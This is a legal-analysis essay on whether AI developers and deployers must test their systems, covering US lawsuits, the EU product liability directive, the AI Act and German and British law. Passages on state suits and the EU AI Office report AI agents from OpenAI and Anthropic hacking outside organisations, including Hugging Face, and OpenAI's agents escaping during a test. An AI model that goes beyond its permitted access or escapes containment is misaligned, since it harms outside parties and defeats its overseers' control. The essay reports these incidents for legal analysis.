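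The jury held Tesla partly responsible for an accident that an inattentive driver had plainly helped to cause, though it didn't find that Tesla had broken a separate duty to test Autopilot. This should worry chatbot companies, whose terms of use often forbid the behaviour that leads to harm. If people predictably ignore a rule, a careful company has a reason to test what happens when they do. The comparison is limited because Autopilot was steering a car, whereas a chatbot harms people mostly by influencing what they do.

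In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed a young user. *K.G.M. v. Meta* wasn't about a chatbot, but it is relevant here because the negligence claim succeeded even though the claimants had already lost their product liability claims. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the judge had held that social media platforms are services rather than products because they are intangible. She thought negligence was more flexible and so "better suited" to regulating new technology.

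SCOCAblog criticises this ruling, arguing that every user gets the same software even if each sees different posts, just as people use identical hammers for different jobs. California courts are divided on this. In *Neville v. Snap*, a case about minors who died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat, another judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. SCOCAblog has the better argument about mass-produced software, but *K.G.M.* shows that claimants can win without that argument.

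The verdict doesn't show that Meta or YouTube ran too few tests. SCOCAblog's account suggests that social media companies test their features extensively, using data on how people behave, to keep them on the platform longer. A company that can measure whether a new feature keeps a teenager on the platform four minutes longer in the evening would struggle to persuade a jury that it couldn't have measured the effect on sleep.

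The law limits who can sue. In November 2026, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims that four school districts had brought against social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Schools that spend money dealing with the effects of chatbots could face the same obstacle, even if the developer did little or no testing.

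### Lawsuits by state attorneys general

State governments can sue without waiting for an injured person to do so. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that he accused the company of negligently designing and selling ChatGPT, failing to warn people of its dangers, misrepresenting its safety and creating a public nuisance.

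On 14 October, eight more states filed their own suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse it of hurrying from one model to the next with too little safety testing. These claims are all still allegations.

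Deception claims may be easier to prove than negligence claims. A family suing for negligence has to show that a proper test would have prevented a particular injury, whereas a state may only have to show that OpenAI said something misleading about safety. If a company told parents it had thoroughly tested its chatbot with teenagers when it had run no such test, the statement would be false even if no teenager was harmed.

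The disadvantage is that such a law only requires companies to tell the truth, so a company could comply by dropping the claim, without testing or changing the chatbot. In practice, a company that wants to sell to families and schools can't easily stop saying that its product is safe, so it has some reason to collect evidence. That incentive is weakest for a developer that never promised anything.

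Iowa has added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states' suits also cite OpenAI's admissions about its agents' hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing can be dangerous if an agent has internet access and the barriers around it are weak. The ordinary duty of care covers that danger too, so a developer may have to both test its model before release and take care that the test doesn't injure outsiders.

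### Asking a judge to intervene in advance

Florida is seeking a temporary injunction against OpenAI as well as penalties. In September 2026, Uthmeier asked a state court to stop the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that Uthmeier also wants the court to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. His lawyers argued that OpenAI had publicly endorsed such restraints. OpenAI replied that it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". There was no reported ruling on the motion by early December.

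If the court granted this request, it would impose a safety requirement before the next model could do any harm, which claims for damages don't do. But the judge would have to decide what an independent guardrail is, who counts as independent and how good the guardrail has to be. A Florida circuit court is not well equipped to answer those questions for a company whose models people use worldwide.

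A narrower order is easier to obtain. In April 2026, a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fuelled his delusions about her. OpenAI had already suspended his account, and Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep it locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). He did not have to decide how language models should be evaluated, because the claimant had identified a specific dangerous user and a simple precaution.

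## What do European and British liability rules add?

American judges disagree about whether a chatbot is a product, but EU legislators have settled the question for courts in the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, and Article 4 lists software among the products it covers. Manufacturers must compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturers weren't careless. The directive doesn't require testing, but a developer that hasn't tested its system will find it harder to defend itself. The EU's AI Act separately requires some testing.

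The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than the date set before a correction in May. The old rules still cover earlier products. But a chatbot launched in 2025 could come under the new rules if a later update changes it substantially, because it can then count as a new product.

### Which products and harms does the directive cover?

Recital 13 in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats AI developers as manufacturers, whether customers install their software or use it over the internet. However, it does not count "information" as a product. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar result in *VI v. Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and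 a reader had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

A chatbot company could also argue that its answers are information. The argument seems weaker than the newspaper's, because a chatbot is software that produces its answers by running, and the preamble states that software can cause damage "through its execution". No court is known to have decided the point.

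Article 6 covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. A child who developed a psychiatric illness after a chatbot turned their conversations sexual might therefore have a claim that American negligence law would probably reject. A customer cheated by an AI sales agent would still have no claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses.

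The directive exempts non-commercial open-source software. A developer also seems to have a defence if a thief releases its model, since the preamble protects manufacturers when someone else takes a product out of the manufacturing process against their will. But a company that builds a model for its own commercial use can count as a manufacturer, so the directive may cover some in-house models that American product liability doesn't.

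### When is an AI product defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. The European Parliament and Council explain that foreseeable use includes the predictable behaviour of children, and that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The developer of a homework chatbot that encourages self-harm couldn't rely on a notice telling children not to discuss the subject.

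Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn after release. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Abungu's argument that American developers shouldn't benefit from opacity they chose supports a similar conclusion.

Manufacturers that keep control of an AI product after sale can be liable for defects that arise later. Courts normally judge a product by the safety people could expect when it went on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control, for example by being able to supply updates, under Article 7 courts use the moment when that control ends instead. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that a defect arose after release, but Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect came from software under their control or from the lack of a necessary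 safety update. A company that tests a hosted chatbot only before launch is therefore taking a considerable risk. However, a safer later version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

### A developer with no test records

Suppose Lena buys an AI system that controls the heating and hot water in her flat. One morning the shower scalds her. The developer suggests that she switched off the temperature limit with a voice command, which she denies. She sues and asks for the records of any tests on how the system controls hot water, but the developer has none because it never ran any.

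Under Article 9, Lena must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her medical records and a plumber's report that the boiler and pipes were sound would probably be enough. The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets.

Article 9 requires the developer to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The developer may have to compile its existing logs and design documents into something readable, but it doesn't have to run the missing tests. This limits what Lena gains from Article 10(2)(a), which requires the court to presume a defect if a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. The presumption applies if the developer hides its test results, but probably not if it truthfully says it has none.

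Lena can try to show that the developer broke a safety rule. Under Article 10(2)(b), courts presume a product is defective if it doesn't comply with a mandatory requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. EU product safety law generally requires manufacturers of consumer goods to analyse the risks and keep technical documentation. If the developer has nothing on file about scalding, it may have broken such a rule. The developer could reply that missing paperwork is a fault in its procedures, not in the product.

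She might also succeed under Article 10(2)(c) by proving an obvious malfunction during ordinary use. The preamble gives the example of an exploding glass bottle. A scalding shower is similar, but the developer uses its story about the voice command to deny that the use was ordinary.

Article 10(4) is more useful in a dispute like this. It applies if, even after disclosure, technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for Lena to prove the defect or its link to her injury. She then needs to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, and Lena wouldn't have to explain how the system works. If she establishes a defect and her injury is typical of it, as scalding is of poor temperature control, the court presumes under Article 10(3) that the defect caused the injury.

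The developer may rebut any of these presumptions, but the missing tests hurt it most when it tries. A competitor in the same position might have simulated 50,000 mornings, many of them after confusing voice commands, and found that the water never became dangerously hot. It could show the judge those results. Lena's developer could offer its engineers' opinion that the system is safe, or run tests now, but a judge may reasonably give less weight to tests designed for a trial, so the developer might lose a case it would have won with good records.

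A cynical company might still avoid testing because the results could be used against it. If the competitor's simulations had produced three scaldings, Lena's lawyers could ask for those results as well. But under strict liability, the company has to compensate her for harm caused by a defect even if it didn't know about the defect. Avoiding the test makes the defect slightly harder to prove, but the company loses the chance to fix it.

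### Risks that nobody could have discovered

Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the company knew, so Lena's developer can't use it if an available test would have revealed the problem.

The defence may also fail when the general risk is known but nobody can tell where it will appear. In *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge applied the 1985 version to patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but at first had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known. The defence could fail for the same reason if a developer knows its chatbot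 occasionally gives dangerous advice but says it couldn't predict the particular conversation. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow this decision, though its reasoning fits AI quite well.

The new directive applies the defence's test to the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. Under California's rule in *Anderson*, a technique invented after a product is distributed doesn't count in deciding whether its risks were knowable. Under the directive, a company still running a model when a new evaluation method appears may have to prove that even this method couldn't have found the defect, which is a strong reason to retest old models.

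Under Article 18, member states can restrict the defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

### Which countries have adopted the rules?

Each member state must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, and knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its act in October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that it applies from 9 December. Austria's government still hadn't sent parliament a bill on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

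Lena could lose her case if the state is late in implementing the directive, because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Judges have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they may not be able to read a new presumption into a statute that contains nothing like it. She might have to sue the state for the delay instead.

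The national laws also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which might help claimants but might also conflict with the directive. Disclosure is a big change in countries whose courts have traditionally ordered little of it. In *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), Germany's chamber of industry and commerce (DIHK) objected to the new disclosure rules on grounds of procedural fairness.

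### Fault and product monitoring in Germany

The directive leaves ordinary fault claims in place, and these remain useful for harm it doesn't cover, such as damage to business equipment. In Germany, section 823(1) of the Civil Code makes people liable if they carelessly and unlawfully injure someone's body, health or property. The courts have used this section to develop a duty to secure sources of danger (*Verkehrssicherungspflicht*), which requires anyone who creates or controls a danger to take the precautions reasonably necessary to protect others. Early cases concerned hazards such as a rotten tree, but the duty now also applies to manufacturers, and nothing in it excludes AI developers.

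German courts have eased the claimant's burden of proof for decades. In 1968, the Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a farmer who had lost more than 4,000 chickens after a vet injected them with contaminated vaccine. It held that once a claimant proves that a defective product caused the damage, the manufacturer must prove that it wasn't at fault. A developer without test records would struggle to prove that.

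A 1988 German case comes closer to a duty to test and keep the results. A reused lemonade bottle had burst and injured a small child. The court held that the bottler should have checked its reused bottles for damage and kept the findings. Because it hadn't, it had to prove that the bottle was sound when it left the plant. This rule covers products with a special tendency to be dangerous, and no German court is known to have applied it to AI. A claimant could argue that it should apply to a model that often fails in ways users can't detect.

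German manufacturers must also monitor their products after sale. They have to collect complaints, follow research and accident reports, and respond to any dangers they find. In 1986, the same court held that this duty can extend to other companies' accessories. The case concerned the death of a man whose Honda motorcycle had become unstable at high speed with another company's fairing attached. An AI developer whose model works with outside software tools could owe a similar duty to watch for dangerous combinations.

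A duty to monitor a product doesn't always include a duty to repair it. In a 2008 case about electric care beds that posed a fire risk, the court refused to make the manufacturer pay an insurer for refitting them. Often a warning is enough. But a chatbot company can update or suspend a model on its own servers far more cheaply than a manufacturer can refit thousands of beds, so a court could reasonably expect more of it.

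### What the AI Act requires, and when

Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code also makes people liable for breaching a statute that protects individuals, rather like negligence per se in the United States. The AI Act may be such a statute. Under Article 9, providers of high-risk AI systems must identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and test the system before release against metrics and thresholds they set in advance.

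If a provider skipped this testing, an injured person could use the breach to prove fault, and could also argue that it triggers the presumption of defect in Article 10(2)(b) of the product liability directive. German courts haven't settled whether Article 9 protects individuals in the way section 823(2) requires, though the Act's stated purpose of protecting health and safety suggests it does.

Article 9 doesn't apply yet, so none of this helps anyone for now. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, partly because technical standards were late. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system that is on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

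The same regulation created a narrower duty that began on 2 December 2026. Companies may not release an AI system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if it will foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. This is much like a duty of care that regulators can enforce before anyone sues. A company can hardly know what its system will reproducibly generate without testing it.

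Developers of the most capable models already have a direct duty to evaluate them. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Providers must document this work, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

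These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that enforcement began a year later. A breach can lead to a fine even if it injures no one, and *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

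The first cases may come soon. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations in summer 2026, the EU's AI Office asked both companies about their security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December.

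Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) may exclude them, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. The exclusion would be harder to rely on if the model was already on sale.

Article 55 is less useful to an injured person than to a regulator. It concerns risks that could affect the whole EU, so a German court might well decide that it doesn't protect individuals for the purposes of section 823(2).

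### The AI liability directive that the EU abandoned

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. The Commission argued that AI's complexity, autonomy and opacity could make it too difficult or expensive for victims to identify who was liable and prove their case.

Under the proposal, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care. Once a claimant had established fault, the court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault influenced what the AI did. The claimant would still have had to prove that the AI's behaviour caused the damage.

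This would have eased Weil's worry about linking an injury to a missing test. The proposal would also have covered claims against deployers and some losses that the product liability directive does not cover. But it would not have required companies to run tests either.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying in its work programme that it foresaw no agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In October 2026, socialist and green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted them to cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. That is a weak answer for an injured person, because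 the Act doesn't itself entitle them to compensation and most of its high-risk duties haven't started.

### Duty and products in Britain

British courts apply general tests of duty to new technologies rather than inventing a new test for each one. In *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that auditors owed no duty of care to a company that had bought shares in reliance on audited accounts that allegedly showed a profit instead of a loss. Lawyers drew a three-part test from the case: the harm must be foreseeable, the parties must be sufficiently close, and it must be fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty.

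The UK Supreme Court corrected this reading in *Robinson v. Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018). Police officers arresting a suspected drug dealer in a busy street had fallen on a 76-year-old passer-by. Lord Reed explained that courts should first look for an established duty, and that the police, like anyone else, had to take care not to injure people by their own actions. Judges need to reason by analogy with earlier decisions, and consider whether a duty would be fair, only in a new type of case.

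Someone physically injured by a consumer AI product can therefore probably rely on *Donoghue* without asking a court to create a new duty. It is less certain that a duty exists when a criminal misuses a model or an AI agent loses a customer's money, because British courts are cautious about both kinds of claim.

Missing tests can also count against a British defendant. *Keefe v. Isle of Man Steam Packet Co.* (2010) concerned a worker's hearing loss and an employer that had failed to measure the noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's breach of duty deprives a claimant of evidence, the court may draw conclusions against the defendant. A claimant who showed that a developer should have tested a model could similarly ask the court to draw conclusions against the developer about what the tests would have found.

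The UK's strict liability rules are in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines a product as "any goods or electricity". A robot with faulty software is plainly a product, but software downloaded on its own may not be. In a 1996 case about the sale of software, an English judge suggested that a disk containing a program was goods but the program alone was not. The Act also lacks the EU's new presumptions about defects in complex products.

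The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, published a discussion paper on AI in July 2025. The Commission warned that autonomous and opaque systems might cause harm for which nobody is liable, but made no recommendations. It is separately reviewing product liability, including whether the 1987 Act suits software and AI.

According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland also has to implement the new directive by 9 December 2026, even though it isn't in the EU. If it does, Lena could use the new presumptions in Belfast, but in Liverpool the developer might argue that software she had downloaded wasn't a product.

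## What must an organisation check before using someone else's AI?

A company that deploys another company's AI is in much the same position as Buick, which fitted a car with a wheel it hadn't made. The deployer owes its own duty of care to the people it puts at risk, and buying from a reputable developer doesn't discharge that duty. A deployer usually can't inspect a model's weights, but it often knows much more than the developer about who will use the system and what could go wrong.

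Suppose a gas supplier licenses a general-purpose chatbot to answer customers' messages. The developer's system card reports good results on household safety. The supplier connects the chatbot to its boiler manuals, some of them out of date, and instructs it to solve problems without sending an engineer. A customer writes that her boiler "smells a bit eggy". She should leave the house and ring the emergency line, but the chatbot explains how to relight the pilot light.

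The developer's tests couldn't have covered the manuals or the instruction, because the developer never saw them. The supplier could have tried the finished chatbot on old messages from its call centre, including vague and misspelt ones. If the chatbot mishandles two in every thousand messages about gas, a test with 300 such messages has about a 55% chance of showing no failures, and a test with 1,500 has about a 5% chance. Since a gas explosion can kill a whole family, Hand's formula probably supports the larger test, or a rule that sends every message about a smell to a person. A bakery that uses the same chatbot to give its opening hours could reasonably do much less.

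Employers already have similar duties when they hire people. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies the ideas of negligent selection (hiring someone without reasonable checks) and negligent supervision (failing to train or monitor them properly) to AI agents. An AI agent isn't legally an employee, but an injured person doesn't have to rely on that comparison, because the ordinary duty of care also covers carelessly choosing or using equipment.

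The duty continues after launch. The supplier should read a sample of conversations, repeat its tests when the developer updates the model, and give someone the authority to switch the chatbot off. If the supplier learned of the bad advice on Monday and left the chatbot running, it would struggle to defend itself over an explosion on Thursday, even if it had tested the chatbot well before launch.

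### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision about a deployer's chatbot came from a dispute with Air Canada over a few hundred dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used the chatbot on the airline's website while looking for a flight to Toronto. According to the chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused.

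In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. A company commits this wrong when it carelessly gives false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer, and that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

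Moffatt had lost only money, for which negligence law usually gives no remedy. Negligent misrepresentation is an exception, but it requires a sufficiently close relationship between the parties. A deployer that deals directly with customers is therefore more exposed to these claims than a developer that has never dealt with them.

No court has to follow the tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the decision "low-level" and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada didn't say what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers, the tribunal member, didn't identify any test that the airline should have run. An airline that could show it had checked 500 of its chatbot's answers about refunds against its own policies would have a much better defence.

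### A German ruling on checks before launch

The chatbot on a German cosmetic clinic's website described the clinic's managing directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither had completed specialist training. A consumer association sued under unfair competition law, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop making such claims or face fines of up to €250,000. The association didn't have to prove that the false answers had harmed a patient.

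The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside firm had trained it only on accurate text. The court held that the chatbot wasn't a third party and that its answers were the clinic's own commercial statements. Eckert (2026) explains in *Liability for AI* that even correct programming doesn't protect the operator under this approach.

The judges added that the clinic would also have lost under the duty of care it had relied on. Prospective patients would obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications, so the clinic should have anticipated that the chatbot might invent an answer and prevented this before the chatbot went online. The judges thought this would have been easy, because the clinic solved the problem after the complaint with a new instruction and a keyword filter.

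This comes close to a duty to test, but it was only an alternative reason for the decision, and the court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the German and Canadian decisions as early signs that judges will hold a chatbot's answers to the same standards as any other text on a company's website.

Later that month, a Munich court ordered Google to stop showing AI search summaries that linked a publisher to scams. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. Google will challenge the judgment, according to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026). Because Google is both developer and deployer, the case offers less guidance to a company that buys its AI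 from someone else.

### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Courts have given lawyers the clearest duty to check what an AI system produces. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers relied on six non-existent cases that ChatGPT had supplied. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

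Some later penalties have been heavier. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 after a lawyer sent colleagues an AI-generated outline that nobody checked. Some of the tools he used were sold specifically for legal research. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco decided fines weren't deterring lawyers enough, so she publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to their professional regulators. She didn't punish their firm, because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such misconduct. In February 2026, a federal appeals court fined another lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*.

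In *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025), the English High Court said that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources. It also said that the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical measures, beyond issuing guidance, to ensure that lawyers do so.

Lawyers' duty to check AI output comes mainly from court rules and professional conduct rules, not from tort. In American federal courts, Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they file a document. A judge can punish a lawyer for citing an invented case even if it misled nobody, whereas a client suing for negligence would have to prove a loss. The rules apply to each filing, not to the tool, so a lawyer who looks up every citation can lawfully use an unreliable chatbot without evaluating it.

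### Errors that nobody can catch

Many AI outputs are much harder to check than a legal citation, which a lawyer can look up in a minute. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) discusses tools that make recommendations to people, who then decide what to do. These tools are often useful because they find patterns that people can't see, which also means people can't tell when a pattern is wrong. For example, some security software learns what normal traffic on a company's network looks like. If an intruder is already there, the software may learn to treat the intrusion as normal, and the company's IT staff can't discover this from its output.

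Selbst argues that negligence law fits such errors badly because it doesn't require people to do the impossible. If adopting the software was reasonable, an employee who misses an error that no human could detect hasn't acted unreasonably. Holding the employee liable anyway would turn negligence into strict liability. Knowing that the software will sometimes fail doesn't change this, because nobody knows which recommendation is wrong. AI could therefore reduce the number of injuries but leave more of the remaining victims without compensation.

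Selbst accepts that the decision to adopt a tool can be unreasonable, and focusing on that decision seems the best way to avoid much of the problem he raises. A company may be unable to catch each error, but it can often measure the tool's error rate. For example, it could search its network for intruders before training software to detect them, then test the software with a hundred mock attacks. If the software missed forty and the company relied on it anyway, a claimant could challenge that decision without explaining why the software missed the real attack. If the company had chosen, tested and monitored the software well, the victim would probably have no negligence claim, just like someone injured by a careful driver.

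Herbosch points out that courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where it may be unclear whether better treatment would have helped. This comparison is a good answer to worries about causation, but it doesn't show what an employee should have done about an undetectable error.

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, would avoid the question by judging an AI system on its overall record. The law would treat the system as negligent if it caused injuries more often than the average for all the humans and AI systems doing the same thing. Suppose human drivers cause four injuries per million miles and AI drivers cause two. If humans drive 90% of the miles, the average is 3.8, so an AI system that causes 3.5 injuries per million miles would not be negligent. Once AI drives half the miles, the average falls to 3 and the same system would be negligent.

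This would give deployers a strong reason to keep records of accidents. But a system with a good average record can still have a serious problem. For example, a car that rarely crashes may often fail to detect wheelchairs. A deployer that knows about such a problem should have to fix it, even if the system's average record is good.

When an AI agent causes harm, Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI*, the user may not have fully chosen the harmful course of action and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Yao would treat an agent that drifted into harm on its own differently from one that planned the work with its user. A court would need a record of the user's instructions and the agent's actions to tell these cases apart, so deployers have good reason to keep one.

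### Does the human reviewer take the blame?

Many organisations have an employee approve each AI recommendation. Htin warns in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that this employee can become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for a badly designed system. People tend to trust machines too much, and their attention wanders when they have little to do. In a 2016 experiment that Htin describes, every participant followed a robot through a simulated fire emergency, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier.

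In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian whom its software had failed to classify correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their predictable inattention.

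Selbst sees two ways for courts to treat people in this position. They could require extraordinary vigilance, which would discourage people from using such systems, or they could require only what an ordinary person can manage, which would leave more victims uncompensated. Courts could partly avoid this dilemma by also considering the employer's conduct.

In a civil case, an employer usually has to pay for its employee's carelessness. But if no reasonable reviewer could have caught the AI's error, the employee wasn't careless, and the victim has to show that the organisation was careless to rely on the review. This should often be possible, because organisations can test their reviewers. If a bank gives each reviewer about a minute per recommendation, secretly adds 50 known errors to the queue and finds that staff catch only 15, it could hardly keep calling the review an effective safeguard.

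Htin would make deployers legally responsible for designing reviews that work. For instance, reviewers might have to record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, and practise on examples of its failures. No general rule of negligence law requires these particular measures, but a claimant could argue that a reasonable deployer would have taken them.

### What contracts can and can't do

Suppose the customer's boiler explodes and injures a neighbour, and an English court holds the gas supplier and the developer liable for £2 million. The neighbour can collect the whole sum from either company, which can then claim a contribution from the other. But if the contract between the companies caps the developer's liability to the supplier at a year's fees, say £60,000, the supplier may have to bear almost the entire loss, even if the judge thinks the developer was half to blame. The contract might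 instead contain an indemnity, a promise by one company to reimburse the other.

The neighbour never agreed to this contract, so it doesn't limit her claim against the developer. If the supplier goes bankrupt, its promise to reimburse the developer will be worth little. Customers have often accepted a company's terms, but English law doesn't let a business use them to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

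Gabison and Xian see a role for contracts because developers can't anticipate every use of their systems and may not want to accept a risk they can't measure. Dividing the risk by contract is sensible when both the developer and its customer understand it. However, Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that contractual limits on liability distance AI's makers from the harm it causes and make injured people less likely to recover compensation. A developer that has passed most of the risk to its customers also has less reason to test for problems in their settings.

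### When the developer won't share its test results

A deployer must take reasonable care even if the developer keeps its evaluation results secret. It can usually test the system through the ordinary interface. The gas supplier, for example, doesn't need the model's weights to see how the chatbot answers messages about leaks. Before testing, a deployer should check that the developer's terms allow the tests it plans.

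A large customer can also negotiate for advance notice of model changes, the right to keep using a version it has tested, prompt reports of serious failures elsewhere, and access to records after an accident. In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to give documentation on capabilities and limitations to businesses that build the models into their own AI systems.

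A small company may have to accept the developer's standard terms, but it can still choose another product or limit what the system does. If the developer won't tell a gas supplier whether it tested the model on gas leaks, and the supplier can't afford to run those tests itself, the supplier should use the chatbot for billing questions and leave gas leaks to its call centre.

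## Must doctors and hospitals test AI before relying on it?

A hospital that buys an AI tool probably has a duty to check that it works on its own patients, at least when a mistake could seriously hurt them. An individual doctor usually doesn't have to test the tool, because the law mostly compares doctors with other competent doctors, and few of them test software. No reported American decision seems to have held a hospital liable for failing to validate an AI system, so both conclusions rest on older cases about people and equipment.

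### How the law judges doctors

Much of American medical law holds doctors to their profession's customary practice, a standard that Choi suggests adapting for AI developers. A patient therefore normally needs an expert to testify that the doctor departed from that practice. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) quotes typical wording, which refers to methods "generally recognized and accepted" by the doctor's branch of the profession.

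English law has a similar rule from *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered serious fractures during electroconvulsive therapy for depression. The doctor had given him no relaxant drug, and staff had barely restrained him. Doctors disagreed about whether either precaution was wise. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that "a responsible body of medical men" accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

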